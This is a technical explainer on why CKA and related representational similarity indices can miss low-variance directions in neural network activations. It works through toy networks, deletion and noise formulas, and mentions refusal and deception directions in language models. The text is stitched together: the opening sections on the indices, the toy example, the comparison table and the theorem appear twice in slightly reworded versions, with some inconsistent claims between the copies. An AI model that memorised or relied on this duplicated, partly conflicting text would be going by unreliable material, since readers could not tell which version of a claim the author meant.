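# Why CKA and similar indices can miss low-variance directions that matter to a network's behaviour

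## What a similarity index compares

A representational similarity index summarises in one number how similar the internal activity of two neural networks is when both process the same inputs. Researchers use these indices to track a network through training, compare architectures, and test whether separately trained networks develop similar internal structure. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the best known, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls it a dominant tool. CKA scores run from 0 to 1, and people tend to read a score near 1 as meaning that the two networks represent the data in the same way.

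That reading can be wrong because CKA depends mostly on the directions along which activations vary most. Two networks can score close to 1 and still differ in a low-variance direction that matters a great deal to their behaviour.

### Four inputs and two neurons

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, one per neuron, called activations. Take a network A with two neurons in the layer of interest and run it on four film reviews: a long favourable one, a long hostile one, a short favourable one and a short hostile one. Say the first neuron outputs 8, 8, 2, 2 and the second outputs 3, 1, 3, 1. Subtracting each neuron's mean (5 and 2) gives the activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron:

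$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 3 & -1 \\ -3 & 1 \\ -3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first neuron tracks length and the second tracks the verdict.

A direction is a unit vector $v$ in the layer's activation space, which here is a plane. An input's coordinate along $v$ is the inner product of its row of $X$ with $v$. The two neurons' axes are directions, and so is (0.6, 0.8), along which the first review has the coordinate 2.6. The variance share of a direction is the fraction of the total activation variance that lies along it, $\lVert Xv\rVert^2 / \lVert X\rVert_F^2$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ (the Frobenius norm) is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Length accounts for 36/40 of the variance, or 90%, and the verdict accounts for the other 10%.

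The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all those before it. In this example the components coincide with the two neurons, which one shouldn't expect in a real network.

A direction's share of the variance depends on the inputs as well as the network. If we drop the two short reviews, the length neuron becomes constant and the verdict's share rises from 10% to 100%, even though the network hasn't changed. The choice of comparison inputs, the examples on which both networks run, therefore helps determine which directions count as large.

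Variance share is also a poor guide to what can be read out of a layer. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from the activations. On network A, a probe for the verdict needs only the sign of the second neuron, which carries 10% of the variance, to get all four reviews right.

Network B has A's two columns with length divided by three and the verdict multiplied by three, so its rows are (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3), (−1, −3). Network C keeps A's length neuron, but its second neuron responds to whether the review names an actor, which the first and last reviews do. Its rows are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, −1), (−3, 1). B keeps all the information in A, but no linear probe on C can sort all four reviews correctly by verdict.

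### Four indices

**Linear CKA.** Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks. The procedure never matches neurons with neurons. It takes the inner product between every pair of inputs, separately in each network, which gives two square tables, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. It then treats each table as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The first row of A's table is 10, 8, −8, −10. C's is 10, 8, −10, −8, which is nearly the same, and B's is 10, −8, 8, −10, which isn't. (The other rows repeat these numbers in a different order.) An equivalent formula works from the columns:

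$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

CKA measures how far two networks agree on which inputs resemble which. A and C score 0.99. A and B score 0.22.

CKA can also use a nonlinear kernel, which scores the resemblance of two inputs in a different way. Kornblith and colleagues found that this gave similar results to the linear kernel in most experiments. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) note in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that almost everyone since has used the linear kernel.

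Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each network such that the inputs' coordinates along the two directions have the highest possible correlation, $\rho_1$. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower network, with $p_1$ neurons, has no directions left. The usual summary is the mean, $\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i \rho_i$. CCA measures how much of what varies in one network also varies in the other, regardless of how much variance each direction carries. A and B score 1. A and C score 0.5, because only one of the two directions has a match in the other network.

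**PWCCA.** Projection-weighted CCA, which Morcos and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces that plain mean with a weighted one:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \lvert\langle h_i, x_j\rangle\rvert$$

Here $x_j$ is the column for neuron $j$ in the first network, and $h_i$ is the column of input coordinates along that network's $i$-th canonical direction, scaled to unit length. PWCCA measures the same overlap as CCA but gives more weight to directions that account for more of the first network's activations. In the toy case, length gets weight 6 and the verdict gets weight 2, so A and C score 0.75. Because the weights come from only one network, swapping the two networks can change the score, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of these measures.

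**Orthogonal Procrustes distance.** This one rotates or reflects the first set of activations so that it lands as close as possible to the second, and reports what distance remains:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert Y - XQ\rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_*}$$

The last term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of $Y^\top X$. CKA's numerator sums their squares instead, which greatly changes the weighting. Procrustes distance compares the shape and size of the two clouds of points. Researchers often divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm first, so that only shape counts. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) proved in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that Procrustes distance carries the same information as the normalized Bures similarity (NBS), which, like CKA, starts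 from the tables of inner products. For centred activations, NBS equals $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_* / (\lVert X\rVert_F \lVert Y\rVert_F)$ and runs from 0 to 1.

An index is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to either network's activations does not change the score. As Klabunde and colleagues stress, the index then cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by that transformation. Three kinds of transformation are common: rotations and reflections (which include reordering the neurons), multiplying all activations by one positive number, and arbitrary invertible linear maps, which can stretch some directions and squeeze others.

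| Index | Rotation or reflection | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | invariant | invariant | not invariant | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Mean CCA | invariant | invariant | invariant | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | not invariant | invariant | not invariant | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Procrustes distance, unit norm (0 = same shape) | invariant | invariant | not invariant | 0.89 | 0.45 |
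| NBS | invariant | invariant | not invariant | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Unlike the other indices, PWCCA is not invariant to rotation. Its weights sum absolute inner products with individual neurons, and a rotation changes this sum by mixing the neurons. Reordering the neurons does not change it.

### Why CKA keeps variance

On the toy example, CCA looks far more sensible than CKA. There is a decent argument for this, which Kornblith and colleagues credit to earlier work by Raghu and colleagues. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activations $X$ by a weight matrix $W$. If we replace $X$ with $XA$ for some invertible $A$, and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$, the output is unchanged. Network B can therefore compute everything network A computes, provided its next layer scales length up and the verdict down. On this argument, a similarity index should ignore stretching that the next layer can undo.

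Kornblith and colleagues reply first with a theorem. Suppose two layers each have $n$ inputs and $p$ neurons, with $p$ at least $n$, and the rows of each activation matrix are linearly independent. We can add rows to each matrix, orthogonal to those already there, until we have two square, invertible matrices, $X'$ and $Y'$. Then $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is an invertible map with $XA = Y$. An index that is invariant to all such maps must therefore give $X$ and $Y$ the same score against any third network, whatever the two networks have learned. (Centring makes the rows sum to zero, which removes one dimension, so the problem already arises at $n-1$ neurons.) In the toy case, giving A and C one extra neuron each, with any activations that aren't a combination of the first two columns, raises their mean CCA from 0.5 to 1.

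This is a real problem for wide layers and small datasets, but more inputs fix it. CKA stays well defined when there are few inputs, but *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that it is sensitive to the ratio of neurons to inputs and can show spurious similarity. Klabunde and colleagues point to a debiased estimator for such cases.

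The second reply is about how networks learn, and I think it carries more of the weight.

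## What a similarity index compares

A representational similarity index is a number that summarises how similar the internal activity of two neural networks is when they process the same inputs. Researchers use these indices to follow a network through training, compare architectures, and test whether separately trained networks develop similar internal structure. The best-known index is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls a dominant tool for such comparisons. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and people tend to read a score near 1 as meaning that the two networks represent the data in the same way.

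CKA depends mostly on the directions along which activations vary most, so two networks can score close to 1 even if they differ along a low-variance direction that matters a great deal to their behaviour.

### Four inputs and two neurons

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, one per neuron: its activations. Take a network A with two neurons in the layer of interest and run it on four film reviews: a long favourable one, a long hostile one, a short favourable one and a short hostile one. Say the first neuron outputs 8, 8, 2, 2 and the second outputs 3, 1, 3, 1. Subtracting each neuron's mean (5 and 2) gives the activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron:

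$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 3 & -1 \\ -3 & 1 \\ -3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first neuron tracks length and the second tracks the verdict.

A direction is a unit vector $v$ in the layer's activation space, which here is a plane. An input's coordinate along $v$ is the inner product of its row with $v$. The two neurons' axes are directions, and so is (0.6, 0.8), along which the first review has the coordinate 2.6. The variance share of a direction is the fraction of the total activation variance that lies along it, $\lVert Xv\rVert^2 / \lVert X\rVert_F^2$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ (the Frobenius norm) is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The length direction has 36/40 of the variance, or 90%, and the verdict direction has the other 10%.

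The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. In this example the principal components coincide with the two neurons, but we shouldn't expect this in a real network.

A direction's share of the variance depends on the inputs as well as the network. If we drop the two short reviews, the length neuron becomes constant and the verdict's share rises from 10% to 100%, though the network hasn't changed. The choice of comparison inputs, the examples on which both networks run, therefore affects which directions count as large.

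Variance share is also a poor guide to what one can read out of a layer. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property of the input from the activations. A probe trained to predict the verdict from network A's activations can get all four reviews right using only the sign of the second neuron, which accounts for 10% of the variance.

Two more networks can be compared with A. Network B has A's two columns at different scales, with length shrunk to a third and the verdict tripled, so its rows are (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3), (−1, −3). Network C keeps A's length neuron, but its second neuron responds to whether the review names an actor, which the first and last reviews do. Its rows are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, −1), (−3, 1). B keeps all the information in A, but C has no verdict neuron, and no linear probe on C can sort all four reviews correctly by verdict.

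### Four indices

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks. The procedure never matches neurons with neurons. It takes the inner product between every pair of inputs, separately in each network, which gives two square tables, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. It then treats each table as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The first row of A's table is 10, 8, −8, −10. C's is 10, 8, −10, −8, which is nearly the same, and B's is 10, −8, 8, −10, which isn't. (The other rows repeat these numbers in a different order.) An equivalent formula works from the columns:

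$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

CKA measures how closely two networks agree on which inputs are similar. A and C score 0.99, while A and B score 0.22. These scores use linear CKA; other versions measure the similarity of two inputs with a nonlinear function. Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice of version made little difference in most experiments, and Davari, Horoi and colleagues noted in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022) that nearly everyone had used linear CKA since then.

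Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, finds one direction in each network such that the inputs' coordinates along the two directions have the highest possible correlation, $\rho_1$. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower network, with $p_1$ neurons, has no directions left. The usual summary is the mean correlation, $\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i \rho_i$. CCA measures how much of what varies in one network also varies in the other, regardless of how much variance each direction has. A and B score 1, while A and C score 0.5 because only one of the two directions has a match.

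Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces that plain mean with a weighted one:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \lvert\langle h_i, x_j\rangle\rvert$$

Here $x_j$ is the column of neuron $j$ in the first network, and $h_i$ is the unit-norm column of the inputs' coordinates along that network's $i$-th canonical direction. PWCCA measures the same overlap as CCA but gives more weight to directions that account for more of the first network's activations. In the toy case, length gets weight 6 and the verdict gets weight 2, so A and C score 0.75. The weights come only from the first network, so swapping the networks can change the score, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

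Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the distance that remains after the best rotation or reflection of one set of activations onto the other:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert Y - XQ\rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_*}$$

The last term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of $Y^\top X$ (the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its main axes). CKA's numerator sums their squares instead. Procrustes distance measures how much the two clouds of points differ in shape and size. Researchers often divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm first, so that only shape matters. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) proved in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that this normalized distance and the normalized Bures similarity (NBS) can each be computed from the other.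 Like CKA, NBS starts from the tables of inner products. For centred activations it equals $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_* / (\lVert X\rVert_F \lVert Y\rVert_F)$ and runs from 0 to 1.

An index is invariant to a transformation if applying it to either network's activations does not change the score. Klabunde and colleagues point out that the index then cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by that transformation. Three common kinds are rotations and reflections (which include reordering the neurons), multiplying all activations by one positive number, and arbitrary invertible linear maps, which can stretch some directions and squeeze others.

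| Index | Rotation or reflection | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | invariant | invariant | not invariant | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Mean CCA | invariant | invariant | invariant | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | not invariant | invariant | not invariant | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Procrustes distance after normalization (0 = same shape) | invariant | invariant | not invariant | 0.89 | 0.45 |
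| NBS | invariant | invariant | not invariant | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Unlike the other indices, PWCCA is not invariant to rotation. Its weights are sums of absolute inner products with individual neurons. A rotation mixes the neurons and can change these sums, although reordering the neurons does not.

### Why CKA keeps variance

On the toy example, CCA looks sensible and CKA looks perverse. A decent argument supports that impression, and Kornblith and colleagues credit it to earlier work by Raghu and colleagues. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activations $X$ by a weight matrix $W$. If we replace $X$ with $XA$ for some invertible $A$, and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$, the output doesn't change. Network B can therefore compute everything network A computes, provided its next layer scales length up and the verdict down. Stretching that the next layer can undo seems irrelevant to what a network does.

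Kornblith and colleagues reply first with a theorem. Suppose two layers each have $n$ inputs and $p$ neurons, with $p$ at least $n$, and the rows of each activation matrix are linearly independent. We can add rows to each matrix, orthogonal to those already there, until both are square and invertible. If we call the results $X'$ and $Y'$, then $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is an invertible map with $XA = Y$. An index that is invariant to all such maps must therefore give $X$ and $Y$ the same score against any third network. (Centring removes one dimension, because the rows then sum to zero, so the result already holds at $n-1$ neurons.) In the toy case, giving A and C one extra neuron each, with any centred activations that aren't a combination of the first two columns, raises their mean CCA from 0.5 to 1.

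This is a practical problem for convolutional image networks, where some layers have more neurons than the training set has examples. In other networks, running more inputs fixes it. CKA stays well defined when neurons outnumber inputs, but *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that it is sensitive to the ratio of neurons to inputs and can show spurious similarity.

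The second and more important reply concerns how networks learn. In the linear case, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, converges first along the directions where the input varies most. Networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components, and because distances between inputs depend mainly on those components, the distances are similar too. An index that is unchanged by any invertible map gives the same score whether two networks match only in their large components or only in their small ones. Kornblith and colleagues took that as a reason to keep variance in the index, as a signal of what is important.

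To support the choice, they trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer of another and counted how often it was at the same depth. The depths matched 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 11.1% with PWCCA and 1.4% with mean CCA.

The gap did not appear in Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The same group compared Transformer translation models on 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more inputs than a layer has neurons, and every index did reasonably well. PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points they measured in the layer. So the evidence that CKA is the better index is strong for image classifiers but rather weak for Transformers, the networks most people now want to compare.

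A component's reproducibility across networks is also an imperfect guide to its importance. In the last hidden layer of the image classifiers, the part that two networks shared had about ten dimensions, one for each class. This is good evidence that the large components matter for sorting pictures into ten classes, but much weaker evidence that the small components do nothing. A behaviour that few inputs trigger could easily depend on those small components. Kornblith and colleagues left open whether another weighting might suit some settings better. The problem with C's score of 0.99 comes from their decision to treat variance as a measure of importance.

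### Small networks, large networks and two ways to fail

CKA is attractive partly because it can compare layers of different widths. One version of BERT, an early language model, has 768 neurons per layer and a smaller version has 512. Their activation matrices have different shapes, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But when both models run on the same thousand sentences, each yields a thousand-by-thousand table of inner products, and CKA compares these tables directly. Procrustes distance can also handle unequal widths. Harvey and colleagues show that its nuclear-norm formula still works, and is equivalent to padding the narrower network's activation matrix with columns of zeros. CKA can also be used to compare networks of different depths. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) averages CKA over all pairs of layers to get a single score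 for two whole models.

A high similarity score between a small model and a large one seems to justify applying findings from one to the other, which is convenient for researchers who study small models because large ones are expensive. It also fits the popular Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that representations converge as models grow. However, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* cautions that raw similarity scores can be biased when there are many dimensions and limited inputs.

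It is hard to check whether a score deserves that trust, because there is no general ground truth for how similar two representations are, as Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) observe in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 such measures. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) suggested judging an index by two standards from statistics, sensitivity and specificity. An index is sensitive if it responds to changes that alter what a network can do, which they measured by the accuracy of probes and by performance on unfamiliar data. It is specific if its score does not change when the network's function is unaffected.

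In the toy example, CKA fails on sensitivity because C scores 0.99 against A despite having lost the verdict. It also fails on specificity, since B scores only 0.22 against A but can do everything A does. Both failures occur in real networks. Ding and colleagues found the sensitivity failure by deleting principal components, and Davari and colleagues produced the specificity failure by moving activations in ways that barely affected the output.

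A direction that a language model's refusal of harmful requests depends on, or one tied to deception, might account for only a small share of the variance in its activations on ordinary text. If so, a small model and a large one might differ along that direction while the CKA between them stayed high.

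## The mathematics of the blind spot

When a network loses one principal component, an exact formula gives the resulting drop in CKA. The formula contains the square of the component's variance, and squaring a small share of the variance makes it much smaller. This is the main reason CKA can miss low-variance directions.

### Deleting a principal component

Write $L_1, L_2, \dots$ for the variances along a layer's principal components, from largest to smallest, $T$ for their sum and $N$ for the sum of their squares. CKA is invariant to rotation, so we can rotate the activation space until each component lies along its own axis. The columns of $X$ are then uncorrelated, and $X^\top X$ is a diagonal matrix with the variances on its diagonal. (Strictly, each entry is a variance times the number of inputs, but that factor cancels in every score below.)

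Deleting component $k$ means setting column $k$ to zero for every input. Call the result $Y$. The CKA formula needs three quantities:

$$\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2 = N - L_k^2, \qquad \lVert X^\top X\rVert_F = \sqrt{N}, \qquad \lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F = \sqrt{N - L_k^2}$$

Dividing the first by the product of the other two gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{N - L_k^2}{\sqrt{N}\,\sqrt{N - L_k^2}} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{L_k^2}{N}}$$

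For a small component the score falls by roughly $L_k^2/2N$, so halving the component's variance cuts the fall to a quarter.

The square reflects what a later layer or a probe could read out. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) considers a linear decoder that tries to reproduce a target value for each input and is penalized for large weights. For a target $z$, the best such decoder outputs $XX^\top z$, up to a constant. If $z$ is the inputs' coordinates along component $k$, scaled to unit length, the output is $z$ multiplied by $L_k$. Linear CKA is the normalized average inner product between the two networks' decoder outputs over random uncorrelated targets. A component that both networks share therefore contributes a factor of $L_k$ from each network, which gives the square. An ordinary probe can use large weights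 to compensate for small coordinates, but the decoder behind CKA is penalized for doing so. CCA corresponds to the same kind of decoder with a penalty on the size of the output instead, so it does not depend on variance.

The same paper discusses the participation ratio, $R = T^2/N$, a measure of how many components share the variance. $R$ is 1 when one component has all the variance and equals the number of components when they share it equally. If $s_k = L_k/T$ is component $k$'s share of the variance, then $L_k^2/N = s_k^2 R$, so the score after deleting component $k$ depends only on $s_k$ and $R$.

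CKA is less sensitive to a component when the others are much larger, so deleting a component with 1% of the variance lowers CKA more in some layers than in others. If a hundred components each have 1%, $R$ is 100 and deleting one lowers CKA to 0.995. If a few components dominate and $R$ is about 3, deleting a 1% component leaves CKA above 0.9998.

### Noise of equal variance, and NBS

Two separately trained networks will often each have a direction with about the same variance, but the two directions will respond to different things. Only rarely will the networks differ just because one lacks a direction that the other has. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, work out a version of the more common case, in which random noise of equal variance replaces the inputs' coordinates along one component.

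Their derivation starts from a form of CKA that Kornblith and colleagues also give. Let $u_i$ be the inputs' coordinates along the first network's component $i$, scaled to unit length, and let $t_j$ and $M_j$ be the corresponding coordinates and variances in the second network. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} L_i M_j \langle u_i, t_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i L_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j M_j^2}}$$

Every component except $k$ is the same in both versions, so those terms contribute $N - L_k^2$ to the numerator. The noise is nearly orthogonal to all the original coordinates if there are many inputs, and Cloos and colleagues treat its overlap with them as zero. The denominator is $N$, because the noise has the same variance as what it replaced. So

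$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx 1 - \frac{L_k^2}{N}$$

Unlike the formula for deletion, the formula for noise has no square root. Deletion also shrinks one of the two norms in the denominator, which partly offsets the drop in the score, whereas noise leaves both norms unchanged. The score after noise is therefore the square of the score after deletion.

In NBS the variances enter unsquared. After a deletion the numerator is $T - L_k$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{T(T-L_k)}$, so

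$$\mathrm{NBS}_{\text{deletion}} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{L_k}{T}}, \qquad \mathrm{NBS}_{\text{noise}} \approx 1 - \frac{L_k}{T}$$

NBS therefore depends on the component's variance share alone. It doesn't matter how the rest of the variance is spread.

The noise formulas apply to the toy networks A and C from the previous section, because C's actor neuron has the same variance as the verdict neuron it replaced and is uncorrelated with anything in A. With variance shares of 0.9 and 0.1, CKA is $1 - 0.01/0.82$, or 0.99, and NBS is 0.90, as in that section's table.

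Cloos and colleagues also tested the approximation on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains, replacing one principal component at a time with noise. The CKA scores followed the predicted quadratic curve, and the NBS scores followed the predicted straight line. This is good evidence that the neglected overlaps are harmless at those sample sizes, from a few hundred to a few thousand rows, but it doesn't show which components matter.

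### An example with four components

If a layer's principal components have variance shares 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01, then $T = 1$ and $N = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.0361 + 0.0001 = 0.3762$.

| Variance share of the component | CKA after deletion | NBS after deletion | CKA after noise | NBS after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
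| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.995 | 0.9997 | 0.99 |

Suppose the network uses only the last component to decide whether to answer a question. Deleting that component destroys the behaviour but leaves CKA at 0.9999, which rounds to 1.00. The first component has 50 times the variance of the last. Deleting the first lowers CKA about 3,200 times as much as deleting the last, and lowers NBS 58 times as much.

Deleting a component lowers NBS further than CKA only when the component's share is below $1/R$, which is 0.376 here. Above that share, CKA falls further, as the top row shows for the first component.

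Even NBS falls only from 1 to 0.995 when noise replaces the last component. That drop is easy to miss, and whether it is meaningful depends on how much the score varies between networks that nobody would call different. Mean CCA drops to 0.75 when noise replaces any one of the four components, but it would drop just as far if that component had been noise to begin with.

Deleting many small components can also leave CKA almost unchanged, even when together they hold a substantial share of the variance. Because CKA squares each component before summing, deleting several leaves it at $\sqrt{1 - \sum L_k^2/N}$, where the sum is over the deleted components. Suppose three components of a layer hold 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05 of the variance, and another 150 hold 0.001 each. Deleting all 150 removes 15% of the variance, yet CKA stays at 0.9998 while NBS drops to 0.92. If a behaviour depended on a pattern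 spread across those 150 directions, CKA would be almost useless for detecting its loss.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the outputs of the two networks' decoders. A small average difference guarantees a small Procrustes distance only if the difference between the two tables of inner products is concentrated in a few dimensions. In this example, the difference between the tables is spread evenly over 150 dimensions. The squared difference in decoder outputs is 0.00015, and the squared Procrustes distance is 0.15, exactly the largest value their bound allows.

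### Directions that are not principal components

The directions that matter for behaviour usually aren't principal components. Researchers often find a refusal direction, for example, by subtracting a language model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones. That difference need not align with the axes of greatest variance. Cloos and colleagues treat only principal components, so the derivation below for the general case is new, and its steps are shown.

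Let $w$ be any unit direction, and let $C = X^\top X$ be the covariance matrix, again up to a factor that cancels. $N$ is the sum of the squared entries of $C$, which equals the sum of the squared variances used above. Define

$$v = w^\top C w, \qquad a = w^\top C C w$$

The first is the variance along $w$. The second is the squared length of $Cw$, the vector of covariances between each neuron and the inputs' coordinate along $w$.

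Deleting $w$ means subtracting from each input its component along $w$, so $Y = XP$ with $P = I - ww^\top$. Since $P$ is symmetric and $PP = P$, the numerator of CKA is

$$\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2 = \lVert PC\rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(CPC) = N - a$$

and the squared norm for the altered activations is

$$\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F^2 = \lVert PCP\rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(CPCP) = N - 2a + v^2$$

Hence

$$\mathrm{CKA}^2 = \frac{(N-a)^2}{N(N - 2a + v^2)}$$

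Subtracting this from 1 and expanding the square, the terms in $N^2$ and $2aN$ cancel, and what remains is

$$1 - \mathrm{CKA}^2 = \frac{Nv^2 - a^2}{N(N - 2a + v^2)}$$

As a check, let $w$ be principal component $k$. Then $Cw = L_k w$, so $v = L_k$ and $a = L_k^2$. The numerator becomes $L_k^2(N - L_k^2)$ and the denominator becomes $N(N - L_k^2)$, so the ratio is $L_k^2/N$, which matches the earlier result.

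The quantity $a$ is never smaller than $v^2$. The difference between them is the sum of squared covariances between the coordinate along $w$ and the coordinates along the directions at right angles to it, and it is zero only when $w$ is a principal component. With $N$ and $v$ held fixed, the right-hand side shrinks as $a$ grows. (Its derivative with respect to $a$ has the sign of $(a - N)(a - v^2)$, which is negative between $v^2$ and $N$.) So for any direction at all,

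$$\mathrm{CKA} \ge \sqrt{1 - \frac{v^2}{N}}$$

Deleting a principal component lowers CKA more than deleting a direction of the same variance that is not a principal component, because in the second case the remaining coordinates still carry part of the deleted pattern.

In the four-component layer, a direction that lies mostly along the last component (weight $\sqrt{48}/7$) and slightly along the first (weight 1/7) has a variance share of 0.02 and an $a$ of 0.0052. Deleting it leaves CKA at 0.99955, which is for practical purposes the same as the 0.99947 that would remain after deleting a principal component with the same share in a layer with the same $N$.

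NBS has a similar lower bound. The nuclear norm of a matrix is at least as large as its trace, and the trace of $PC$ is $T - v$, so NBS can't fall below $\sqrt{1 - v/T}$. But the tilt reduces NBS's sensitivity more. Deleting the same tilted direction lowers NBS to 0.995, about half the drop caused by deleting a principal component with an equal share of the variance, which lowers it to 0.990.

With a stronger tilt, NBS can lose its advantage over CKA. A direction with weights of about 0.61 on the first component and 0.80 on the last has a variance share of 0.19, the same as the third component. Deleting the third component leaves CKA at 0.95 and NBS at 0.90. Deleting the mixed direction leaves CKA at 0.970 and NBS at 0.986, so CKA is now more sensitive. The variance share of a refusal direction is therefore not enough to predict how far NBS will fall when that direction is deleted. The unsquared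 formula gives the largest possible fall for a given share, and the fall can be much smaller if the direction correlates strongly with the large components.

### Singular values and their squares

Ding and colleagues explain the difference between Procrustes distance and CKA with a simplified case. Suppose two activation matrices have the same singular vectors, meaning that the same patterns across inputs appear in both networks, at different strengths. The strengths are the singular values, $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ in one network and $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$ in the other, and each is the square root of a variance. Then

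$$d^2 = \sum_i (\sigma_i - \tau_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2\tau_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \tau_i^4}}$$

where $d$ is the Procrustes distance. Procrustes compares the singular values themselves, and CKA compares their squares, so its terms are of the fourth order and the largest singular values swamp the rest.

Networks A and B from the previous section fit this case. A has singular values 6 and 2, and B has 2 and 6. The formulas give $288/1312 \approx 0.22$ for CKA and, after normalization, $\sqrt{32/40} \approx 0.89$ for the distance, as in that section's table.

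Setting one $\tau_k$ to zero covers deletion too, and the squared Procrustes distance is then exactly $L_k$. For the last component of the four-component layer, the distance is 0.1. Scaling both matrices to unit norm leaves it at 0.1 to three decimal places, on a scale that runs to about 1.41. That looks far more noticeable than a CKA of 0.9999, though part of the difference comes from the final square root.

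This is a special case, since two trained networks won't share all their singular vectors, and Ding and colleagues suggest it may help explain their results. It does show that the squares can make CKA misleadingly high or low. If we multiply the coordinates along the last component by ten, its variance rises from 0.01 to 1 and CKA falls to 0.54, although the next layer could undo the change, as with network B. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a related result, in which strong irrelevant noise lowers the CKA between otherwise identical representations.

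### Does an angular version see more?

Both CKA and NBS are cosines, so some researchers take the arccosine and work with the angle. The arccosine of NBS is the angular Procrustes distance, as Harvey and colleagues showed, and the arccosine of CKA gives angular CKA. Cloos and colleagues rescale each angle into a score from 0 to 1:

$$\text{angular score} = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(\text{score})$$

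Angular CKA is reportedly more sensitive than CKA to low-variance components, and angular Procrustes is reportedly more sensitive than NBS. The proposed explanation is that the arccosine is steep near 1, so a tiny change in the score produces a noticeable change in the angle.

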